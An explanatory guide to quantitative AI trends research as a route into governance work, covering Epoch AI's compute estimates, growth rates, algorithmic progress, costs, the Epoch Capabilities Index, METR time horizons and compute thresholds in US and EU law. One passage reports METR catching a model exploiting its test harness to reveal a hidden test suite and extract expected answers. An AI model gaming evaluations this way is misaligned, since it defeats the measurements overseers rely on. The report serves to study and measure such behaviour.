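# Quantitative AI trends research as a route into governance work

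## What is quantitative AI trends research?

Quantitative AI trends research measures how artificial intelligence is developing and projects those measurements into the future. Researchers estimate how much computing power goes into AI systems, what it costs, how well the systems perform and how they affect the economy. Governments use the results when they write rules for AI, so the field is one route into AI governance work.

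A typical question might come from an official in early 2025 who is considering a rule for every AI model whose training takes more than 10^26 calculations, and who wants to know how many models it will cover in two years. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, published in May 2025 by the research nonprofit Epoch AI, gives a median estimate of around 30 models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The first model in Epoch's data to exceed the threshold, xAI's Grok-3, had come out only that February.

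The projection starts with the largest training run of each future year. Epoch estimates its size from what a developer will spend on the computing cluster, how many calculations per second each dollar of hardware buys, and how long the run lasts. For example, using prices and speeds from Epoch's ranges, a hypothetical $3 billion cluster would contain 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each. Each chip can do about 10^15 calculations per second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so a 100-day run comes to about 3.5 × 10^26 calculations. Epoch then estimates how smaller runs are distributed below the largest one, based on the pattern from 2010 to 2024, when a few models were near the top and many were far below. Finally, it extrapolates the yearly number of "notable" models (those that set a record, are highly cited, cost a lot, are widely used or matter historically), draws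 that many from the distribution, and counts those above the threshold.

For someone planning the size of a regulator, the range matters more than the median. Across Epoch's three scenarios, the number of models above a fixed threshold of 10^26 runs from about 10 to about 80 by 2027, and from 61 to 528 by 2030. The low figures come from a scenario in which spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion and only one or two developers keep up. The high figures come from one with a $1 trillion cluster and more than 50 models near the frontier in 2030. The scenarios also involve judgement. An early version of the median scenario implied more electricity than Epoch thought the world could supply, so the team cut the cost of its largest 2030 cluster from roughly $300 billion to $200 billion. The count also depends on what counts as one model. Epoch treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1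 as one because the Chinese company DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3, but a law that counted each released variant would catch more.

The question was a practical one. Mayank Adlakha, an official at the UK's science and technology department, advised the Epoch team during the work, according to its acknowledgements. The EU, whose threshold is ten times lower, soon faced the same problem. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it.

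### Basic terms

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single calculation on two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that a developer uses to train a model. FLOP/s, with the slash, is a speed, the number of operations a chip performs each second. Training a model with 10^23 FLOP costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* (2026). The threshold in the official's question is a thousand times that much compute.

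A compute threshold is a legal or policy line, stated in FLOP, above which a model or its developer faces extra duties. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes the two best-known examples. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, though the provider may argue otherwise. The 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report on models above 10^26 FLOP.

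Doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double at its current rate. If something grows by a factor *g* each year, its doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*. Epoch estimates that the training compute of the largest models has grown about 4.6-fold a year, which means it doubles roughly every five and a half months. A doubling time depends on which quantity is measured and over what period. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You of Epoch tracks the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Luke Emberson, also of Epoch, tracks the total stock of such chips, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The two figures do not conflict, because they measure different quantities and Emberson's longer period includes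 a surge in 2023 that Josh You's leaves out.

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance, due to better methods. It matters for any fixed compute threshold, but its rate is very uncertain, with Epoch AI citing estimates from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. If an ability takes 10^26 FLOP to produce today, then in two years it would take about 3 × 10^25 FLOP at the slow rate, still above the EU's threshold, or under 4 × 10^24 at the fast rate, well below it.

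A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method, so that scores from different models are comparable. Benchmarks become less useful once the best models get nearly everything right, because the scores bunch at the top. One remedy is a capabilities index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines at least four benchmark results per model into a single score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the record as 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, against 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before it. The points have no natural unit, but they are used to rank models and show the pace of improvement. The rankings are probabilistic. For example, Epoch gives Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

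### How the field began

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute", set the pattern for this research. It started from the premise that AI advances through better algorithms, more data and more compute, and that compute is by far the easiest of these to measure. OpenAI's researchers estimated the number of operations used to train well-known systems, from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero in 2017, aiming for accuracy within a factor of two or three. They found a 300,000-fold increase, or a doubling every 3.4 months. At the 18-month doubling time of Moore's law, the rule of thumb for progress in computer chips, the increase would have been about 12-fold. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on the future of AI, recorded the finding but noted that it had not verified the calculations or looked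 for other reports on the issue.

Jaime Sevilla, a Spanish mathematician and computer engineer, began a doctorate in AI at the University of Aberdeen in 2020 and was surprised to find nobody tracking AI trends systematically. *The Epoch AI Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI* (Henshall, 2024) describes how he and a friend, Pablo Villalobos, spent their spare hours going through papers and recording how much computation and data each important model had used. The job was too big for two people, so Sevilla paused his doctorate and called for volunteers. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* dates the resulting group to 2021.

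In early 2022 the volunteers published "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning". The eras were the decades before deep learning, the deep learning years from about 2010, and the period of very large models that began around 2015. The paper drew enough attention for Sevilla to seek money from philanthropic donors. At a retreat in April 2022 the group decided to become an organisation, and chose the name Epoch with the help of a Twitter poll.

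OpenAI published an analysis and, later, an addendum, while the 2022 volunteers published their dataset and kept adding to it, so that anyone could check an entry or recalculate the trend. The database is free to reuse with credit and, according to Epoch AI, now covers more than 3,700 models.

### Who produces the figures

Epoch mostly studies the inputs to AI (training compute, chips, data centres and spending). It also runs benchmarks and builds economic models. The other main producers of this research only partly overlap with it.

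METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, publishes estimates of their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At the 50% rate, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. The company Artificial Analysis benchmarks the models now on sale and compares their prices and speeds. Stanford University's AI Index gathers data on AI from many sources into a yearly report.

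The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI specialists and "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting contests) about what AI will be able to do and by when. The AI Futures Project models how soon AI might automate AI research and how fast progress would then go. It is best known for its scenario *AI 2027*.

Official bodies also produce figures. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models, and the International Energy Agency has estimated AI's electricity demand. Measurement teams at AI companies evaluate models before release and study usage data, which records what people ask the models to do.

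These producers rely heavily on one another. In its report on 2025, Epoch AI (2026) describes a software benchmark that METR is paying for, data work that the AI Index commissioned, and a method for comparing benchmark scores that it developed with Google DeepMind. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project told Epoch that his team had used the ECI to set the rate of software progress in its model. Our World in Data's chart of large AI systems presents Epoch's data. A reader who finds the same growth rate in several respected sources may be seeing one estimate repeated, and an error in Epoch's database would spread widely before anyone caught it.

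### Epoch AI today

Epoch is small given how influential its numbers are. It had 13 employees in June 2024 and 21 full-time staff at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* listed 22 people in March 2026, ten of them in research or research-engineering posts. Most of the others built the website and its data tools, designed graphics or ran operations, which fits an organisation whose main product is public charts and databases.

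By its own count, Epoch published more than a hundred outputs in 2025. Most were short: 38 "data insights", each built around one graph, and 40 newsletter issues. The number of longer reports and papers fell by 30%, to 14. The website had 987,000 active users, and Epoch logged 107 notable mentions in the media and in others' reports. It spent about $5 million, which came from donations and paid commissions. It also became an independent nonprofit with its own board, after operating under a sponsor. Its work has since widened beyond counting FLOP. In autumn 2026, its researchers reported that GLM 5.3, a freely downloadable model, could build working attacks on recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

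*What is Epoch?* (Sevilla, 2025) explains that Epoch AI may point out the consequences of a policy but makes no official policy recommendations, though staff may give personal opinions. For example, Epoch might estimate how many developers a compute threshold would affect, and add that keeping the rule's scope narrow would mean raising the threshold. A think tank would normally go on to argue for raising it or leaving it alone. The May 2025 projection likewise concludes that a fixed threshold will require either a larger regulator or adjustments to the threshold, but doesn't recommend one over the other.

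The distinction is real but smaller than it sounds. The rule covers conclusions but not the choice of subject, and Sevilla says that Epoch has "an opinionated view on what questions are most important". A projection that hundreds of models will be regulated helps people who want the threshold raised, whatever its makers intended. Outsiders also sometimes miss the distinction. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), a newsletter article that uses Epoch's figures, calls Epoch a think tank. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, which works on AI policy, told Epoch that all camps in Washington trust it and do not suspect it of motivated reasoning. Her remark comes from testimonials that Epoch selected and published, so it is weak evidence of how Washington in general sees the organisation, but it illustrates the trust that the rule is meant to earn.

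### Three kinds of job

Independent researchers, government analysts and people who work on measurement at companies all carry out this research, and each group sees the official's question about 10^26 FLOP differently.

An independent researcher builds the projection and publishes it with its data and caveats. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Join us in understanding the path of AI* advertised for researchers at two levels of seniority and for an engineer to build cybersecurity benchmarks. The engineer's duties include securing the test environments so that the AI being tested can't escape.

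A government analyst has to turn the projection into advice. The analyst checks whether Epoch's definition of a model matches the one in the statute, decides whether to plan for 10 models or 80, and tells a minister how much confidence to place in the number. The analyst may also have commissioned the projection.

Measurement staff inside a company have access to facts that the other two lack. A developer can look up its model's training compute, while outsiders have to infer it from hardware, cost or test scores if the developer discloses too little. In mid-2025, Epoch listed 33 models above the EU's compute threshold. It rated nine of those compute estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative, and it could not rule out that a further 22 models were also above the threshold.

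## How are the main trend figures made?

When a developer publishes enough about a model, outsiders can work out its training compute either by counting the operations that training required or by starting from the chips used and how long they ran. Growth rates, costs and estimates of algorithmic progress all build on these calculations, so errors in the calculations also affect those figures.

### Training compute

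The counting method needs the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the number of training tokens (the words or pieces of words that the model reads). To process one token, the model does a multiplication and an addition for each parameter, which makes two FLOP. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much computation, or four more FLOP. This gives the usual formula:

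training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient test because Meta published all the inputs. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU's threshold.

The hardware method uses a different formula:

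training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it reaches in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. Meta's model card gives 30.84 million H100 hours for the 405B model, which is already the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. An H100's peak speed is about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format that Meta used, and Meta's technical paper reports utilisation of 38% to 43%. At 40%, the total is 30.84 million × 3,600 seconds × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.40, or about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

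The hardware-based figure is about 16% higher than the parameter-based one. The two would match at a utilisation of about 35%. Some of the gap probably comes from time the chips spent restarting after failures, which would count towards chip hours but not towards a utilisation rate measured during normal running. The parameter-based formula also leaves out some smaller operations. A 16% gap is negligible for almost any policy purpose.

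Few models are this well documented. In *Estimation*, the guide to its database, Epoch AI prefers counting operations where possible, because the hardware method usually involves guessing utilisation. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended assuming 30% for large language models in an early summary of both methods, and Epoch now gives 30% to 50% as typical for large training runs. Using the wrong end of that range changes the estimate by a factor of about 1.7. The number format can matter more, since chips are much faster at low-precision arithmetic. The makers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported a week of training on one chip but not the precision they used, and Epoch AI calculates that this alone could change the estimate fourfold.

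The counting method is easy to misapply to "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold, while counting all of them gives 6 × 10^25, well above it.

Both methods are also becoming harder to apply, because developers now do more after the main training run. They train models further by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and they use other models to generate training data. A formula that multiplies parameters by the tokens in the original dataset misses all of this. *Training Compute Thresholds* notes that, with the exception of DeepSeek, the makers of reasoning models have not given detailed information about how they divide up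 their compute. (Which of these operations count in law is a separate question.)

For the most secretive developers, analysts use indirect evidence. Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute relies on secondhand reports of how long the training took and what hardware it used. When even such reports are missing, Epoch estimates compute from benchmark scores. It collects models whose compute is known and, for each benchmark, fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then uses the curves to find how much compute typically produces the undisclosed model's scores, checks the result by holding out some of the benchmarks, and combines it with whatever is known about the developer's resources.

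This last method assumes that the secretive developer is about as efficient as the others. If it is more efficient, the estimate will be too high. Epoch reduces this error by comparing models of similar efficiency. For leading language models from 2024, it used only comparison models that were at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. Because Epoch derived these estimates from performance, they can't be used to study how performance depends on compute. Epoch labels them in its database so that researchers can exclude them.

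Epoch AI gives each entry one of three confidence ratings, which represent 90% intervals. The true value should lie within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "likely" one and a factor of 31 of a "speculative" one. A confident estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has a range of 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25, so the model might fall on either side of the EU's threshold. For a speculative estimate, the top of the range is almost a thousand times the bottom.

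### Growth rates

If compute multiplies by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year. Researchers therefore plot the logarithm of each model's compute against its release date and fit a straight line:

log₁₀(compute) = a + b × year

The yearly growth factor is 10^b. Epoch's 4.6-fold a year for the largest models corresponds to a slope of about 0.66.

Epoch AI checked its training compute trend by splitting it into number of chips, chip speed and training time, and fitting a separate line to each for frontier models released after 2018. The three growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and each part's share of the total growth is its logarithm divided by the sum. If the number of chips doubled each year while chip speed grew 1.4-fold and training time 1.5-fold, compute would grow 4.2-fold, and the extra chips would account for 48% of that growth.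 When Epoch AI combined its real slopes, the result was statistically indistinguishable from the slope fitted directly to compute. It had utilisation figures for only 22 models, too few to say much about whether chips are being used more efficiently.

An error in one model's compute estimate has little effect on a long trend. For example, if the true growth rate is 4.6-fold a year and the last model's compute is wrong by a factor of three, a line drawn from the first point to the last will give a rate between 4.0 and 5.3 over eight years, but between 2.7 and 8.0 over two. A proper fit uses all the points, so a single error affects it less, but it can't remove an error that all the recent models share. The newest estimates are often the weakest because developers publish less than they used to.

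The start date can matter even more. In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, the second version of its test suite, and published the doubling time of its time horizons from three starting points. The doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, or growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in the same release. Extended two years from there, the slowest trend would give a horizon of about 70 hours and the fastest almost 1,600 hours.

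There is no purely statistical way to choose between the doubling time from the full series and the one from recent data alone. If progress sped up in 2024, the older data no longer reflects the current trend. If it didn't, using the short series mostly adds noise, and METR had only 11 record-setting models in the new version to begin with. Analysts who give only one doubling time are assuming either that progress sped up or that it didn't, even if they don't say so.

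The trend also depends on which models are included. OpenAI's 2018 series ended with AlphaGo Zero, an unusually large system for its time, and implies growth of more than 11-fold a year. Epoch's much larger collection gives less than half that. On 5 November 2026, METR published a review of internal data at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the figures differ because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look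 fast.

### Algorithmic progress

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they infer it from cases in which a newer model matches an older one with less compute. If a 2023 model needed 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain score and a 2025 model needed 10^24, the requirement fell tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. Researchers attribute any improvement that extra compute can't explain to better algorithms, a category that includes better training data.

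The standard estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 that measure how well models predict the next word in two collections of text. They fitted an equation in which prediction errors fall as models get more parameters and data, and each parameter and token reduces errors more each year. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a reduction of just under threefold a year. Their 95% interval of 5 to 14 months gives the range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year.

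Later estimates are higher. The benchmark-linking method that Epoch developed with Google DeepMind in 2025 suggested that the compute needed for a given ability falls roughly sixfold a year. In December 2025, Aaron Scher estimated 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models released from 2023 to 2025. He described his analysis as quick and said it might contain major mistakes. At 60-fold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take less than 3 × 10^22 in two years, and far more developers could afford it.

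These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues measured next-word prediction, so their estimate covers the main training run. Benchmark scores also reflect the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, which improved a great deal after 2023. Scher looked only at models that reached a given score with less compute than any model before them. He called the result "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly later developers can reproduce a level already reached. Many of these later models learn from the outputs of larger models, and the estimate doesn't include the larger models' compute.

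Scher's approach suits the question of how soon an ability will become cheap, but it probably overstates how fast methods improve. The model trained with the least compute at each level tends to be one whose compute Epoch has underestimated, or one whose developers tuned it to the benchmarks. The threefold figure, however, describes a period that ended in 2023, so using it for current models assumes that the rate hasn't changed since. It makes sense to test any policy that depends on capabilities spreading to smaller developers at several rates.

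Access to a company's records removes some of the guesswork. METR could see Anthropic's training and compute data, and it was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the recent acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, although Infobae reports that METR considered this number very uncertain. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

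### Costs

The cost of a training run depends on what is included. Analysts usually quote the amortised hardware cost, which counts only the share of the chips' working life that the run used. If an H100 costs $30,000 and runs continuously for four years, each hour costs about 86 cents, and the 30.84 million chip-hours used to train Llama 3.1 405B come to about $26 million. Servers and networking add to that. Renting the same chips at $2 an hour would have cost about $62 million. Buying the roughly 16,000 chips Meta used would have cost about $480 million, but Meta still had them after the run.

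Electricity is a small part of the cost. Epoch AI's formula multiplies the 700 watts that an H100 draws by 1.82 to include the rest of the server, and by about 1.08 to include cooling and other losses in the building. By this estimate, the Llama run used roughly 42 million kilowatt-hours, or $3.4 million of electricity at 8 cents each. The main source of error is the assumed life of the chips. If they are obsolete after two years instead of four, the amortised cost doubles. Large buyers also keep their prices secret, and the cost of Google's chips is hard to estimate because Google designs them itself.

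Developing a model costs much more than its final training run, because the total includes salaries, data, experiments and failed runs. These costs rarely appear in public accounts, but company totals give a sense of the scale. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Such totals also include the cost of serving customers, so dividing them by the number of models doesn't give the cost of developing one. A regulator can use the cost of the final run to judge who could afford to copy an existing model, but needs the full development cost to judge who could afford to develop the next one.

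The published price of using an AI system is per token. This is easy to track but doesn't reliably show what it costs to complete a task, since models differ greatly in how many tokens they use. For example, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 with token prices 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps, the new model scored higher at less than a third of the old one's cost. It must therefore have used fewer than half as many tokens, if the mix of tokens was similar. On another test, of longer assignments, it produced only 22% fewer output tokens, which makes the output about 38% cheaper at the new prices. A chart of falling AI prices could therefore show a drop of 20%, about 38% or more than two thirds, all based on OpenAI's figures.

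Cost per task can still mislead if the model fails most of the time. GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, gives agents up to eight hours for realistic jobs in fields such as law, finance and chip design. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) lists the average cost of an attempt alongside the success rate, and dividing one by the other gives the cost of each success:

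| Model | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $51.41 | 12% | about $430 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16.29 | 10.9% | about $150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $53.99 | 9.6% | about $560 |

Even the figures in the last column are too low for a real business, because somebody has to check the work and discard the failures. SemiAnalysis also thinks safety filters hurt the results of Opus 5.5 and Astra. Astra comes first if the three fields in which the filters intervened are excluded.

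### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers rarely test a new model on the same benchmarks as one from two years ago, because the old benchmarks have become too easy. The ECI can still compare the two by using models with scores on more than one benchmark. If one model has scores on an easy and a medium benchmark, and another has scores on the medium benchmark and a hard one, the overlap shows how the benchmarks compare in difficulty, and so how the models compare with each other.

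Epoch gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*. The predicted score is an S-shaped function of the gap between model and benchmark:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability (*C*) equals the benchmark's difficulty (*D*) should score 50%. The slope (*s*) sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *s* that best fit all the real scores at once. The equation doesn't use the models' release dates or training compute, so researchers can use the results to study both.

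Adding ten points to every model and every benchmark would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match. Epoch therefore had to choose two fixed points, and it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The current record is 174, a rise of 24 points in the 15 months since GPT-5, compared with 20 points in the 14 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The fit can't show whether a point at the top of the scale represents the same improvement as a point lower down.

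The index is least reliable for the newest models, which are usually the ones people care about. Near the top of the S-curve, a large difference in capability produces a tiny difference in score, so a new model's position depends on a few very hard benchmarks. The index also depends on which tests it includes. Most benchmarks have answers that a computer can check, and developers train their models on similar problems. According to Infobae, METR raised this concern about Anthropic's version of the index, which it thought might exaggerate the real improvement.

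### Time horizons

METR's time horizon avoids arbitrary points by measuring difficulty in human working time. METR first pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent try each task six times, checks the results for cheating, and fits a curve to the successes and failures. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes this as a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, the same S-shape that the ECI uses:

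probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. If *h* is two hours and *k* is 0.6, the model would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes. The 50% and 80% horizons then differ by a factor of about five, so a horizon is ambiguous unless its success rate is given.

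The estimates are rough even when the method works as intended. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under three hours to more than twelve. The estimates also depend on the tasks. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Both changes made progress look faster, and the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 without any new models.

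Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. In that analysis, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's estimates for leading models passed through this range between GPT-4, at under four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an hour, which may have made progress in that period look faster than it was.

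Some models also cheat on the tests. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June and caught the model putting exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite, and extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup, and the measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

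By May 2026, METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best models reliably. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a warning next to the estimates: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them, using estimates for the rest. When a model succeeds on nearly all the tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond the data and has to be extrapolated.

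METR released a new version on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of their update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The figure is secondhand, and its accuracy depends on how well METR estimated the human times for its longest tasks, which are the most expensive to check.

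METR also tried tasks that a computer can't mark. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards open-ended tasks and was not surprised by the results.

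The writer Ramez Naam bases a broader objection on this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that tasks that can be scored automatically as pass or fail are tidier than real work, so any trend measured on them will overstate what AI can do in a job. As evidence, he uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. The horizons there are far shorter than METR's trend would imply, and at OpenAI they also grew much more slowly between June and October. He uses hardly any Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released equally detailed figures. AI's poor results on METR's tasks requiring judgement support his point about the level of ability, but they come from a single round of testing and can't yet show how fast that ability is growing.

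## How do trend figures become legal thresholds?

The compute thresholds in law are nearly always powers of ten, but the duties attached to them differ a good deal.

| Rule | Line in FLOP | What it triggers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, with safety duties | Enforceable since August 2026 |
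| European Commission guidelines (2025) | 10^23 | Likely status as a general-purpose model, with documentation and copyright duties | In use, not legally binding |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26, with a revenue test for heavier duties | Transparency and incident reports, safety frameworks | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26, with a revenue test | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |

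### Thresholds in US law

Under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP had to tell the federal government about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the parameters that training produces) and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP. The order also covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. These figures were to apply until the Commerce Secretary defined the technical conditions for reporting, but no final rule had replaced them when President Trump revoked the order.

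Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated the cost of training a model at each threshold in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* He assumed H100s at $2 an hour, running 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, and added 50% for bugs and other problems. Training with 10^26 FLOP would cost about $104 million, and training with 10^25 FLOP about $10 million. He thought very few companies had spent $100 million on one run, but many had spent more than $10 million, probably including France's Mistral. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected.

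California kept the number 10^26 and added a test of company size. SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers who train such a model must publish a report on it before release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue, must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks.

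The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. Governor Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test. Large developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

### The EU's lines

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk because it is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission, the provider must notify it within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must then test the model, including with adversarial attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents,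 and protect the model and its hardware from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that don't comply.

A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the argument must rest on the model's capabilities, so good safeguards alone won't exempt it. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider that does no safety work while it waits for an answer is taking a legal risk.

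A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines added a lower threshold for deciding whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the consultation paper had proposed 10^22. The Commission says that 10^23 is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large dataset. By the usual formula, however, such a model would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, more than Meta used for its 405-billion-parameter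 Llama. Many models of that size will therefore fall below it.

The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?* cites an Epoch count of at least 201 models above even the higher threshold, 10^23 FLOP, and another 126 that might be. The threshold is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose however much compute it took, though a smaller model can be if it has a wide enough range of abilities.

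The guidelines also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider, but only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the training compute of DeepSeek-V3. Very few companies will use anywhere near that much compute to fine-tune a model.

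### Did Epoch's data set the EU number?

Public evidence doesn't show that Epoch's database determined the 10^25 threshold, although people sometimes claim it did. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute and AI policy, told TIME for its 2024 profile of Sevilla that the database was an invaluable resource. It could have been invaluable to people discussing the threshold without being the reason they chose that number.

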